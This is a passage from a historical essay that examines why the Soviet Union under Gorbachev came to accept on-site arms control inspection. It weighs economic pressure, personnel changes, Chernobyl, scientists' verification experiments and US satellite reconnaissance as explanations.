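Inspection itself saved Moscow almost no money. Moscow had to receive foreign teams and send its own abroad, and the savings came only from the weapons that a treaty removed. Economic pressure could still explain why Moscow accepted inspection, if it did so to get treaties that cut weapons. The Stockholm agreement is harder to explain this way because it cut no forces. Brooks and Wohlforth do not claim to account for "each microanalytical decision or bargaining position", and they suggest that ideas may explain such finer choices better than money does. The terms of inspection look like one of those choices.

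The dates are a larger difficulty. The financial figures below are from Brooks and Wohlforth, set beside the main steps on inspection.

| Year | Budget deficit (% of output) | State debt (% of output) | Step on inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 2.4 | 20 | Stockholm agreement |
| 1987 | 6.2 | 22 | INF Treaty signed |
| 1988 | 8.8 | 36 | INF inspections begin |
| 1989 | 11 | 43 | — |
| 1990 | 14 | 55 | Chemical weapons and conventional forces agreements |
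| 1991 | 20 | no figure | START signed |

Moscow signed the two agreements that broke with its old position on inspections before its finances collapsed. Brooks and Wohlforth themselves date the radical turn in Gorbachev's foreign policy to 1988, by which time his attempt to speed up the economy had clearly failed. Their argument is strongest for the troop cuts announced that December and for START. For 1986 and 1987, it has to rest on fear of economic trouble to come, which the October discussions support.

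Earlier leaders also knew about the decline. The historian Mark Kramer pointed out that Politburo transcripts from 1980 onwards are full of worried remarks about Soviet power, yet neither Brezhnev nor his next two successors would have considered Gorbachev's liberalising steps. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that the earlier leaders had begun to retrench by slowing military spending and privately ruling out an invasion of Poland when the Solidarity movement threatened Communist rule there.

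In *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, Trachtenberg (2014) suggests that the country's economic problems may have moderated Soviet policy well before Gorbachev. He thinks the Soviet leadership had understood these problems since the late 1960s. His best evidence is a Politburo session of 10 December 1981, at which Andropov said that Soviet troops would stay out of Poland even if Solidarity took control.

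This is a strong answer on Poland, but it makes the acceptance of inspection harder to explain. If the leadership had known about the decline since the late 1960s, it refused mandatory inspection for more than fifteen years despite that knowledge. A defender could cite Moscow's limited inspection offers between 1977 and 1984 as early signs of movement, but the offers were still limited in 1984, when growth was near its lowest and American pressure near its height.

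## New people: the explanation from appointments and control of the bureaucracy

In 1984 Gromyko had been foreign minister for twenty-seven years, and Dmitry Ustinov, a former manager of the arms industry, had been defence minister for eight. By the middle of 1987 the Soviet Union had a new party leader, a new foreign minister and its third defence minister in three years. The explanation from new people links this turnover to the Soviet acceptance of inspections. According to this explanation, economic worries and new ideas were both present in Moscow before 1985, but the officials who guarded military secrecy could block anyone who acted on them until Gorbachev replaced or bypassed those officials.

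### How Moscow decided what to offer

From 1969 a Politburo commission supervised the arms talks. Officials called it the Big Five because its members came from five institutions. Savel'yev and Detinov, who took part in its work, describe it in *The Big Five* (1995). Below it, a working group of experts known as the Little Five prepared the papers. Porfirenko's *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* (2007) lists the five institutions as the Defence Ministry, the Foreign Ministry, the KGB, the government's Military-Industrial Commission and the Central Committee, which sent its defence and foreign relations departments. Thirty to forty people came to the meetings.

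A delegation could offer nothing until these institutions had agreed on its instructions. Nazarkin (2021), who led the Soviet team in the START talks from 1989, recalls in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* that settling the instructions was no easier than negotiating abroad. He still thinks the arrangement was necessary, because each institution looked after a different side of national security. But three of the five places belonged to the Defence Ministry, the arms industry and the KGB, which all had secrets to keep from inspectors. The KGB was also responsible for catching foreign spies, and every inspector would be another foreigner to watch.

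The military also controlled information about Soviet weapons and military plans. Dobrynin told a conference with former Carter administration officials (transcript held by the National Security Archive) that the Foreign Ministry had known almost nothing about either. Soviet diplomats did not know the Russian names of their own bombers and missiles, so in his telegrams from Washington he used the Western name "Backfire" for a Soviet bomber. He once asked Gromyko to let the diplomats negotiating about bombers see some at a factory or an airfield, but this proved impossible. With so little access itself, the ministry was badly placed to propose admitting American inspectors.

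As a diplomat, Dobrynin had reasons to blame the military, though he called the problem a gap in communication rather than a disagreement, and he thought the Five had helped. Others describe much the same monopoly. Lambeth (1990), in *Is Soviet Defense Policy Becoming Civilianized?*, written for the American research organisation RAND, found that before Gorbachev the Defence Ministry and the General Staff had almost exclusive control of doctrine and force planning, and considerable control over arms control positions. Civilian specialists at the Moscow institutes had had little access to policy for nearly two decades. CNA (2024), another American research organisation, concluded in a study of Russian arms control that the military's influence depends partly on whether it can monopolise information and keep civilians out.

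Some decisions never reached a wider circle. Vitaly Kataev, a missile engineer on the Central Committee staff who helped to organise the working group, told American interviewers that a few Central Committee secretaries responsible for defence had decided with the defence minister to deploy the SS-20. He said they had acted under pressure from the design bureaus and without consulting experts.

The arms industry could still get its way in Gorbachev's first months. In July 1985, the Central Committee and the government approved two large research programmes on missile defence and space weapons that the industry had proposed, although expert reviewers had been sceptical about the technology. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, finds that worries about upsetting the nuclear balance played essentially no part, because the industry's procedures normally left them out.

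Gorbachev kept this machinery and changed some of the people in it. Zaikov, who headed the Politburo commission by October 1986, was an insider who oversaw the defence industry. But the commission members who signed a paper, published by Holloway, that was sent up before Reykjavik included Dobrynin and Alexander Yakovlev as well as the defence minister and the head of the KGB. Gorbachev had recently made Dobrynin and Yakovlev secretaries of the Central Committee. Yakovlev, a former ambassador to Canada, was among the most committed reformers in the leadership.

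### Shevardnadze's ministry

Shevardnadze's replacement of Gromyko in July 1985 had the clearest effect on inspection. Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, argues that Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West from the start but had no concrete plan, while Gromyko carried on as before. Because Shevardnadze knew little about diplomacy, he relied more on his officials and gave negotiators abroad more freedom. Hotta credits Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and the Soviet diplomat at the talks with winning acceptance of inspection at Stockholm over the objections of the KGB and the military, in a dispute that reached the Politburo in June 1986.

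In February 1986 Nazarkin told Shevardnadze, the new minister, that Moscow was wrong to make a treaty on long-range weapons depend on a binding American promise to stay in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. He suggested that Moscow instead announce that it would leave the new treaty if the Americans broke the old one. Shevardnadze took notes and did not react. Three years later Nazarkin became head of the delegation, and in September 1989 Shevardnadze brought the same proposal to a meeting with the Americans in Wyoming. Gromyko's ministry had offered less room for such suggestions, but even under Shevardnadze this one took three and a half years to become policy.

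### The generals' plan to abolish nuclear weapons

The boldest Soviet proposal of Shevardnadze's first year came from the military. In the spring of 1985 Marshal Akhromeyev told Georgy Kornienko, then a deputy foreign minister, that he was secretly preparing a programme to eliminate all nuclear weapons. He was working with General Nikolai Chervov, who headed the General Staff's Legal and Treaty Department, and a few other experts. Kornienko supported the idea. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, the draft was more or less ready by midsummer, but the drafters held it back until they thought the leadership would accept it. They decided the time had come after Gorbachev met Reagan at Geneva in November. At the end of December Akhromeyev took the plan to the defence minister, Marshal Sergei Sokolov, Kornienko took it to Shevardnadze, and Chervov took it to the Crimea, where Gorbachev was on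 holiday.

Gorbachev announced it on 15 January 1986. The National Security Archive (2016) has published the letter in which he described its three stages to Reagan:

1. Over five to eight years the two superpowers would halve their long-range nuclear weapons and remove all their medium-range missiles from Europe.
2. From 1990 Britain, France and China would freeze their arsenals, and all the nuclear powers would give up tactical weapons and nuclear tests.
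3. From 1995 all of them would destroy whatever remained, and finish by the end of 1999.

The plan also required a ban on weapons in space, which would have stopped SDI.

Andrei Grachev, Gorbachev's spokesman and later his biographer, writes that the plan's drafters put the chance of American agreement close to zero and wanted a strong negotiating position and a propaganda success. General Viktor Starodubov, a Soviet arms control expert, recalled Akhromeyev reasoning that if the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union could make full use of its superiority in conventional weapons. The plan's first stage would also have removed the Pershing II missiles that frightened Soviet commanders.

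Gorbachev took the plan more seriously than the General Staff, which had drafted it. In Grachev's account, he "trapped" the military into supporting deep cuts by adopting its own proposal. The announced plan also offered on-site inspection, so an officer who now rejected foreign inspectors on principle was contradicting a plan that his own chief had sponsored. Grachev was writing some twenty years later about a man he had served, and Gorbachev may not have foreseen this advantage when he approved the draft in the Crimea.

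The commitment was also loose. Gorbachev had offered inspection as part of disarmament, and officers could still object to any particular inspection. Within months they objected to inspection in the Stockholm talks, which involved no disarmament. Hotta finds that Soviet diplomacy changed little just after the January announcement, despite what Gorbachev was saying in public.

The plan's origin makes it hard to describe this as a conflict between reformers and soldiers. Akhromeyev had promoted radical disarmament before Gorbachev's advisers did, and some of those advisers later distrusted the plan because it came from the General Staff. Chernyaev welcomed it in his diary in January 1986 but dismissed it in his memoirs as mainly military propaganda. At Reykjavik, Akhromeyev led the Soviet side in the working group on arms. Nazarkin says that the START negotiators later used the group's results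 as the framework for their treaty, and that military experts helped negotiate its inspection rules.

### Chernyaev and Yakovlev

Gorbachev's personal advisers had the most influence when they could get him to reject what the institutions had prepared. Before Reykjavik, Akhromeyev, Kornienko and another senior diplomat, Yuli Vorontsov, drafted instructions that gave priority to nuclear tests and space weapons. Chernyaev told Gorbachev that the draft would not surprise Reagan. He wanted him to begin with a 50 per cent cut in long-range weapons and then propose removing all medium-range missiles from Europe, leaving the British and French forces aside.

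Gorbachev rejected the draft and took most of this advice. The story comes from Chernyaev's memoirs, but Holloway compared it with the working papers and found Chernyaev's influence in the final Soviet position. Holloway also thinks Gorbachev probably could not go beyond the points the Politburo had approved. So an aide without a ministry's backing could persuade Gorbachev to reject a draft by the chief of the General Staff, though the Politburo still had to agree to the result.

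Yakovlev's main contribution was a memorandum he sent Gorbachev on 25 February 1987, recommending that he negotiate on medium-range missiles separately. At Reykjavik the Soviet side had insisted on one package covering medium-range missiles, long-range weapons and missile defence, and the talks had been stuck ever since. Yakovlev argued mainly from American politics. Reagan had lost authority in the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran, a presidential election was approaching, and Moscow had little time left to sign anything with him. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear testing, and Yakovlev thought a new initiative would limit the damage to its reputation in Europe.

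The Politburo agreed the next day. In the excerpt from the session published by the National Security Archive (2019), Gorbachev's and Shevardnadze's remarks follow the memorandum so closely that Yakovlev's influence is hard to doubt. But the old guard also voted for the decision. Gromyko formally proposed it, and Ligachev and Sokolov spoke in favour. Gorbachev had probably settled the matter with colleagues before the session began. Without this decision, the INF Treaty could hardly have followed that year.

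### The Oka missile and Rust's flight

Two months later Gorbachev got his way by excluding the objectors from the talks. The Americans wanted the treaty to cover the SS-23 (Oka), a new Soviet missile. The Soviet military had tested it only to 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit of 500, and Sokolov and Akhromeyev were both on record against including it. On 13 April 1987 Shevardnadze agreed in principle with Shultz to include shorter-range missiles, and Gorbachev confirmed this the next day.

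Akhromeyev would normally have attended such a meeting, but Gorbachev and Shevardnadze invited him only after a break, when the talk had moved on to long-range weapons. They did not tell him what they had conceded. Press reports gave the impression that he had been there throughout. Shevardnadze wrote in his memoirs that Akhromeyev had sat beside Gorbachev during the discussion, but Savranskaya and Blanton checked this against the transcripts and found it untrue. On 16 April Gorbachev told the Politburo that his conversation with Shultz had been "good but empty". The published excerpt from that session contains nothing about the Oka, and Gorbachev did not formally announce the concession to the Politburo until July.

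In the Central Committee building, Sokolov called the decision a "state crime". Then on 28 May a West German amateur pilot, Mathias Rust, flew a single-engine Cessna across hundreds of miles of Soviet airspace and landed near Red Square. The humiliation gave Gorbachev a reason to dismiss Sokolov and other senior officers who opposed his policy. He replaced Sokolov as defence minister with General Dmitry Yazov, whom Savranskaya and Blanton describe as more loyal and less ambitious.

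The dismissals came too late to explain why Gorbachev turned towards inspection. Moscow had signed the Stockholm agreement while Sokolov was defence minister, and in April Gorbachev had offered Shultz stricter verification than Washington was ready for. The dismissals may have made it riskier to obstruct the treaty, but they did not end resistance to it. Officers kept raising the Oka missile until about a week before the December summit, and the leadership responded by threatening Party discipline.

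On 16 October 1987, when Zaikov's commission met to discuss the INF talks, Akhromeyev presented an item on whether to tell the Americans the Oka missile's real range. The accompanying paper put the range of one version at up to 600 kilometres and recommended not disclosing it. A small circle of senior officers had long known that the Oka could fly further than its tested range, which was the basis for excluding it from the treaty. Less than two months before Moscow signed a treaty with extensive inspections, its arms control bodies were still trying to hide a missile's capabilities.

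Party members in the Legal and Treaty Department, which had helped draft the abolition plan, met on 29 December to air their grievances about the treaty. Savranskaya and Blanton report complaints about the size of the Soviet concessions and poor communication between ministries, but none about foreign inspectors. If those complaints reflect the meeting as a whole, these officers objected more to losing missiles and being bypassed than to being inspected.

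### Did the appointments cause the policy?

Gorbachev picked most of these people, so their arrival cannot fully explain why he wanted the policy. If he promoted Chernyaev and Yakovlev because he already shared their views, this explanation depends on new thinking. But he seems to have chosen Shevardnadze and Yazov more for trust than for any known views on arms control, and advisers can shape what a leader wants even if he appointed them for other reasons. The best evidence of this is Yakovlev's memorandum, which led Gorbachev to drop a condition he had defended at Reykjavik four months earlier.

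Gorbachev also had convictions that did not come from his advisers. In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, Zubok describes a moral repugnance towards nuclear weapons that may have kept Gorbachev from learning more about the arsenal than he needed. One minister remembered him showing no interest in the technical side of missiles at a 1987 meeting on SDI. This repugnance can explain why he wanted disarmament whoever advised him, but not why he accepted inspection. It may have increased his advisers' influence, since a leader who avoids technical detail depends on others to judge which secrets are worth keeping.

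The later history of the Big Five is a better test of this explanation. If inspection depended on having reformers in the right posts, it should have stalled when opponents gained ground, as they had by 1990. At a meeting on 30 March that year, Nazarkin heard the members argue about whether the country needed START at all. Baklanov was the most hostile and sent Gorbachev a separate opinion against the treaty. In April he cited a *Washington Post* article about Soviet concessions as proof that the treaty served only the Americans, but Gorbachev overruled him.

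In July 1991 six officials signed the arms control recommendations for the Moscow summit, where Gorbachev signed START. Porfirenko's list of the signatories includes Baklanov, Yazov and Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB. All three owed their posts to Gorbachev, and in August all three joined the attempt to overthrow him. Their signatures may mean only that they had lost the argument, and three years of INF inspections had already made foreign inspectors familiar. Even so, Gorbachev won approval for the most elaborate inspection system of the period from a group that included these opponents. His own authority seems to have mattered more than who sat on the committee.

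Lambeth reached a similar view in 1990, arguing that the civilian specialists had influence only as long as the leadership indulged them, while the Defence Ministry and the General Staff still worked out the operational details of policy. The most important appointment was therefore probably Gorbachev's own, in March 1985. Savranskaya and Blanton attribute much of the earlier paralysis to a highly centralised system under three ailing leaders: Brezhnev in his last years, Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko. That helps to explain the timid Soviet offers of the early 1980s, but not why a still vigorous Brezhnev signed the first SALT agreements without inspectors in the early 1970s.

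## Learning: the explanation from experience

From March 1985 Gorbachev had the authority to admit inspectors, but his position on inspection kept changing for the next two years. In February 1986 he told the Party Congress that verification without disarmament made no sense. By April 1987 he was offering access to missile factories. According to the learning explanation, his experience in office changed his mind.

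### An uncommitted thinker

In *Political Learning by Doing*, the political scientist Janice Gross Stein (1994) describes Gorbachev as an "uncommitted thinker" on security, with few settled beliefs to defend, and as a motivated learner, because he was committed to reform at home. He faced what psychologists call an ill-structured problem. Nobody in Moscow could say exactly what a secure Soviet Union would look like or which steps would lead there. A leader with such a problem has to try something, see what goes wrong, and revise both his policy and his idea of the problem. Stein argues that Gorbachev worked this way and learned fast because his initiatives soon produced reactions he could judge them by.

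She also draws on experiments in which people with no firm views on a subject worked out what they believed from what they had done. A leader new to arms control might therefore make an offer for tactical reasons and later come to believe in it. If this happened to Gorbachev, it matters less whether his early offers were sincere.

Much of Stein's evidence comes from interviews, including one with Gorbachev in April 1993. As a retired politician, Gorbachev had reason to remember himself as open-minded, but his interpreter, Pavel Palazchenko, also told Stein that he made almost no major decision without expert advice. Psychologists who studied Gorbachev's personality from a distance rated him low on creativity and predicted that he would readily take solutions from his advisers. Another study classed his speeches as traditionalist until March 1985 and ardently reformist from then on. Stein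 does not trust the earlier speeches, because a Soviet politician could not speak freely before he reached the top, so the change in his speeches may make his learning look faster than it was.

The explanation from experience makes different predictions from the explanation from ideas. If Gorbachev already believed in mutual security when he took office, mainly his opponents held him back, and his offers should have grown as he gained control over those opponents. If he learned, his offers should have changed after particular events, in the direction those events pointed. He did have some new ideas before he took office. Chernyaev writes in *Gorbachev's Foreign Policy* that Gorbachev told Margaret Thatcher in December 1984 that the nuclear age required "new political thinking". But Chernyaev explains that the phrase then meant only a need for dialogue, a search for areas of agreement and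 an ability to live together. Gorbachev could have believed all of that and still refused inspections.

The explanation also has to account for why earlier leaders did not learn from their own failures. The Moscow institute director Georgi Arbatov told Stein that Andropov, as General Secretary, had concluded that the war in Afghanistan had no military solution, but had not gone on to review the rest of Soviet security policy. Gorbachev drew broader conclusions from his setbacks. A critic can reply that Gorbachev's desire for reform was therefore the main cause, and that experience only showed him how to pursue it. Stein partly accepts this, since she thinks learning depends on a leader's motives and openness.

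### What Chernobyl taught about secrecy

Early on 26 April 1986 the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded. The first report to the Politburo was badly wrong. According to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), the energy ministry reported that firefighters had put out the fire by 3.30 a.m., that the core was cooling and that nobody needed to evacuate the nearby town. Moscow made no public announcement for nearly three days. On the morning of 28 April workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected the fallout, and that evening the Soviet news agency TASS issued a statement of a few sentences.

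The Politburo had met earlier that day. According to the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986), Gorbachev said they must issue a statement quickly, and several colleagues agreed, including KGB head Viktor Chebrikov. Dobrynin pointed out the Americans would notice the radioactive cloud anyway. Gromyko wanted wording that would not cause panic. Nobody in the published record argued for silence, although the members were already two days late and had little reliable information to give.

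The Politburo learned more on 3 July, when a government commission reported on the causes of the Chernobyl accident. The National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session* (1986) records Gorbachev asking why Moscow first heard about the radioactive cloud from the Swedes. An official answered that his service had informed the Ukrainian government within hours, but the party chief of neighbouring Belarus said nobody had told him. Viktor Bryukhanov, the plant's former director, said he had not known of a similar accident at the Leningrad station in 1975. Vladimir Dolgikh, the Central Committee secretary for heavy industry, blamed the "super-secretiveness" of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran the nuclear weapons industry and had overseen the reactor's design.

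Soviet officials had usually defended secrecy as a way to keep information from foreigners, but at Chernobyl it had also kept a plant director from learning about the dangers of his own reactor. According to *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986), Gorbachev responded by insisting on telling the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the world what had happened. He said that openness would be "a great victory for us", partly because the West already knew the facts. But he limited the principle to whatever was "not a specifically military issue", which excluded almost everything an arms inspector would want to see.

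Even on civilian matters the openness was partial. On 8 May the health ministry raised the permitted radiation dose for the population tenfold, and up to fiftyfold in special cases. On 22 August the Politburo's Chernobyl group was dealing with thousands of tons of contaminated meat. Its protocol had advice attached to spread the meat around the country and mix it into sausages and tinned food, one part to ten of normal meat. The public learned of these decisions only after the journalist and parliamentary deputy Alla Yaroshinskaya copied the secret protocols in 1991.

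Three days after that August protocol, the chemist Valery Legasov opened the Soviet presentation to the IAEA in Vienna. He spoke for about five hours, and his frankness impressed Western specialists who had expected evasions. But his delegation laid most of the blame on the operators. In July the commission had told the Politburo that a flaw in the control rods could briefly speed up the reaction as the rods entered the core. The Vienna report did not explain this, and the IAEA's safety advisers fully recognized the flaw's importance only when they revised their findings in 1992.

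### The two conventions

Gorbachev also used the accident in his diplomacy. In July, Weiland's *Soviets put a smile into peace talk*, a Reuter report from London, described it as a launching pad for Gorbachev's proposals on the control of nuclear energy. Western leaders wanted something similar, and on 26 September 1986, four days after the Stockholm agreement, the IAEA's member states adopted two conventions, both of which the Soviet Union signed that day.

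The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when a release of radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another country. The state where the accident happens must immediately notify the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. It must then supply what it knows about the probable cause, the size and composition of the release, the weather and its own protective measures, and answer requests for more information. The convention covers any reactor, including military ones. It does not require states to report nuclear weapons accidents, but they may do so voluntarily.

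The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency requires less. A state may ask any other party for help, and that party must promptly decide whether it can provide it and on what terms. The requesting state directs the work on its own territory, and the helpers must protect any confidential information they come across.

Neither convention allows foreigners to enter a country uninvited or to check whether a government has told the truth. The Soviet Union accepted a new duty to inform others of a nuclear emergency, but it did not accept inspection. The notification convention also sets no numerical threshold for a release that "could" matter abroad, so the government responsible for an accident is the first to judge whether it has to report.

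### Was Chernobyl the catalyst?

Zubok argues that Gorbachev wavered between orthodox nuclear strategy and his wish to abolish nuclear weapons until Chernobyl "forced his hand". In Zubok's account, Gorbachev decided immediately after the accident to seek a breakthrough, which led to the Stockholm agreement. Shevardnadze later said that the tragedy "tore the blindfold from our eyes". Hotta, however, concludes that the accident was not the decisive impetus for the Stockholm agreement.

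The dates fit either view. Weiland reported apparently significant Soviet concessions at Stockholm in July, less than three months after the Chernobyl accident. But the Western analysts he cited traced the new flexibility to a May meeting where Gorbachev attacked his own diplomats' propaganda methods.

The July records support Hotta. The dispute over inspectors at Stockholm had reached the Politburo only weeks earlier, yet nobody in the published parts of the Chernobyl session connected it with the accident. The only foreign inspection anyone mentioned was of civilian reactors, when the commission passed on its experts' warning that international inspectors would "ostracize" this type of reactor. Gorbachev's exception for military matters also counts against a link to Stockholm, where the question was whether foreign officers could examine Soviet troops. In December 1985, almost five months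 before the accident, he had already offered Reagan inspectors at nuclear test sites.

Chernobyl probably had more effect on Gorbachev's attitude to the weapons themselves. At another Politburo session that Chernyaev recorded, he said that one or two more such accidents would be worse for the country than a nuclear war. The accident also damaged the ministry that guarded most of the country's nuclear secrets, and he spent much of the July session attacking its officials. This made later openness easier to defend, though it does not explain the first steps.

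### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Six months before Chernobyl, Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had already proposed letting foreigners work near a nuclear test site. He had taken part in official reviews of space-based missile defence and had accompanied Gorbachev to London in December 1984. In 1983 he had founded a committee of Soviet scientists against nuclear war, which exchanged visits with the Federation of American Scientists. The Americans did not realise at the time how close he was to power. Von Hippel (2013), a Princeton physicist who then chaired the federation, writes that Velikhov belonged to Gorbachev's "brain trust".

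Velikhov raised the idea in October 1985 at a conference in Copenhagen, two months after the Soviet Union paused nuclear testing. Von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025), in *An appreciation*, recall him saying that Moscow would let a foreign group place seismometers around its main test site, near Semipalatinsk. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) quote his speech in a fuller first-hand account in Physics Today, *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*. He proposed a non-governmental laboratory to detect nuclear explosions and said that its founders would not need anyone's permission.

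At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that Soviet and American scientists jointly run seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Velikhov, who had just returned from Chernobyl, spent a weekend consulting colleagues and seeking government approval, then signed an agreement with the NRDC's chair, Adrian DeWind. When the Politburo discussed the project, some members strongly opposed opening Soviet territory without getting the same in return. The American seismologists reached Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July.

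American opponents of a test ban claimed that the Soviet Union could hide a test among earthquakes by setting off the bomb in a huge, deep cavern, which would weaken the tremor 300-fold. To answer this objection, the team brought seismometers that could record higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally use. A Norwegian recording from 1979 shows why this helps. A distant earthquake dominates the trace between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, but between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz a sharp spike stands out, from a Soviet test of only half a kiloton.

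The two teams set up three stations, beginning with portable instruments on a granite outcrop less than 200 kilometres from the test site. They later put permanent seismometers in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. They set off chemical explosions nearby to measure how well the rock carried seismic waves, which a monitor needs to know to judge a blast's size from its tremor. Soviet seismologists went to Nevada two years later.

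This was a small security concession, because the Americans were far from the test shafts and had no Soviet nuclear tests to record while the Soviet halt lasted. The political benefit came within a month. On 8 August Representative Edward Markey showed the first seismogram on the floor of the House, which voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton if Moscow continued its own halt. The Senate did not vote for a halt until 1992.

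The three physicists took part in these events, so they have reason to rate their own influence highly, and they rely partly on Velikhov's memoirs. But they had foreigners working near Semipalatinsk before the Stockholm agreement, which supports their account on one important point. Velikhov used that success to arrange further visits, including one to the disputed radar near Krasnoyarsk. In 1989 he took an American group to a laser at the Sary Shagan missile defence site, which the Pentagon had described as part of a secret Soviet counterpart to SDI. They found only low-powered lasers, and the operators said they had failed to get a detectable reflection even from a satellite fitted with a reflector. Secrecy had made the installation look more dangerous than it was, and the visit corrected this with almost no loss to the Soviet Union.

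### A warhead on the Black Sea

The Black Sea test of 5 July 1989 went further because it exposed an actual warhead. The Soviet Union wanted a treaty to limit American nuclear cruise missiles at sea, which could reach Moscow from the waters around Europe. American negotiators refused, arguing that nobody could tell nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones without intrusive checks. Roald Sagdeev, a Soviet space scientist who had succeeded Velikhov as head of the scientists' committee, wanted to know the distance at which radiation detectors could find a warhead on a ship.

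Velikhov obtained the missile cruiser *Slava*, the flagship of the Black Sea Fleet, for one day. Gorbachev backed him, but Yuli Khariton, who had led the design of the first Soviet atomic bomb, objected. The crew loaded a nuclear-armed cruise missile into a launcher while the ship lay off Yalta. A helicopter carrying a neutron detector from Moscow's Kurchatov Institute picked up the warhead from as far as 70 metres. The neutrons came from the spontaneous splitting of plutonium-240, a minor isotope in warheads. On deck, Cochran and the physicist Steve Fetter measured the warhead's gamma rays with an American detector, and a Soviet physicist did the same with his own detector. The gamma-ray spectrum showed that the warhead contained both uranium and plutonium.

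The helicopter crew had found a warhead without boarding the ship, which answered part of the American objection. But 70 metres is very close to a warship, and the scientists knew in advance which launcher to look at. A navy would have to let inspectors approach every vessel, and it could still hide warheads ashore.

The test is better evidence of how far Soviet practice had moved than of why it first changed, because inspectors had by then been working under the INF Treaty for a year. Moscow also had a bargaining motive, since it was trying to limit weapons in which the Americans had the advantage. Soviet physicists later disclosed that their helicopter system had previously flown over American nuclear-armed ships, so the Soviet military already knew some of what it could do.

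### What Gorbachev took from the summits

Savranskaya (2014), in *Bringing Down the Walls*, writes that Gorbachev saw the United States as a warmongering imperialist power when he took office. His first meeting with Reagan, at Geneva in November 1985, did little to change this. Zubok quotes him telling a small circle afterwards that Reagan would make a good neighbour at a country house but left "a dismal impression" as a political partner. Savranskaya and Blanton nevertheless argue that an important change began at Geneva, and that from then on he came to see that Reagan represented American voters and was constrained by them, and did not simply speak for the arms industry.

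If so, Gorbachev was slow to learn the lesson. After the Reykjavik summit, eleven months after Geneva, he complained that Reagan could not free himself from the military-industrial complex and was "unable to handle his gang". Yet in July 1986 the French president, François Mitterrand, had already told him that Reagan had common sense and that American politics was not "set in stone". Richard Nixon had also assured him that the Geneva meeting had slowly changed Reagan's thinking.

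Gorbachev spoke of Reykjavik as a breakthrough, with a psychological effect on him "comparable to Chernobyl". He told the Politburo that it had raised them to a new level of understanding about disarmament. He then dropped the link between medium-range missiles and SDI that had caused the summit to fail, which is the clearest case of the trial and error that Stein describes. Savranskaya and Blanton think his fear of SDI had faded by then, partly because Velikhov and Sagdeev doubted it would work and partly because the two summits had built some trust.

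The dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov, recently back from internal exile, argued for the same step at a forum in Moscow in February 1987. Von Hippel and his co-authors believe his speech helped persuade the Politburo. Savranskaya and Blanton find evidence in Gorbachev's internal papers that other people persuaded it, and Yakovlev's memorandum supports their finding.

In Moscow on 30 March 1987, Thatcher told Gorbachev that Soviet forces in Europe, together with memories of the invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia, frightened Europeans. He brought this up repeatedly when the Politburo discussed military doctrine. A government that knows it frightens its neighbours has a reason to let them inspect its forces. But Moscow had announced far-reaching proposals on verification in late March, at about the time of her visit, so she can hardly have prompted them.

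Gorbachev later called his April 1987 talks with Shultz a turning point as well. Shultz explained that he would have to defend the treaty before the Senate, and Gorbachev joked about sending people to help him. Gorbachev already knew that the Americans needed verification, since he had promised Reagan at Reykjavik, before the bargaining began, that he would satisfy that need.

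## Satellites: the explanation from the falling value of secrecy

When Gorbachev promised Reagan verification at Reykjavik, he was offering to give up secrets, and how much the Soviet Union would lose by this depended on what the Americans already knew. In 1955, when Moscow turned down Eisenhower's plan for mutual aerial photography, the Americans knew little about where Soviet weapons were. By 1986 American satellites had been photographing the country for a quarter of a century. According to the explanation from the falling value of secrecy, inspectors could by then learn little of military importance that the photographs had not already shown.

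### What the photographs showed

Corona, the first American photographic satellite, flew from 1960 to 1972. McDonald and Widlake (2012), in *Looking Closer and Looking Broader*, a history from the agency that ran the satellites, put its resolution in 1963 at 10 to 20 feet, so objects closer together than that merged on the film. Gambit, which first flew that year, improved this to about two feet. An improved Gambit, whose best resolution was still secret in 2012, flew from 1966 to 1984. Within its first year, American military analysts could identify and count individual types of military vehicle.

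Gambit photographed small areas in detail, while Hexagon, in use from 1971, searched large ones. One frame of Hexagon's film could cover a strip 370 nautical miles (685 kilometres) long. When Hexagon's images showed something new, the operators pointed Gambit at the spot. The Americans used the two satellite systems to find and count missile silos, estimate how hard the silos would be to destroy, and watch submarines under construction at Severodvinsk on the White Sea.

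Hexagon also carried a mapping camera from 1973 to 1980. Its pictures gave the Americans more than 70,000 target positions and helped them aim at newly discovered installations, as Moscow had feared Eisenhower's flights would.

These satellites dropped their film in capsules that aircraft caught in midair, so the pictures arrived late. The KH-11, in service from late 1976, sent its pictures down electronically. According to a post in the forum thread *KH-7 GAMBIT-1 / KH-8 GAMBIT-3 / KH-9 HEXAGON*, someone at the Pentagon could see a picture of Moscow about an hour after the satellite took it. That speed made it much easier to follow troops on the move.

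Soviet officials could learn some of this from *Soviet Military Power*, a handbook the Pentagon published in the 1980s with drawings based on satellite photographs. The 1983 edition showed a new submarine being fitted out at Severodvinsk, and the 1985 edition showed an air-defence missile still in development.

### What the photographs missed

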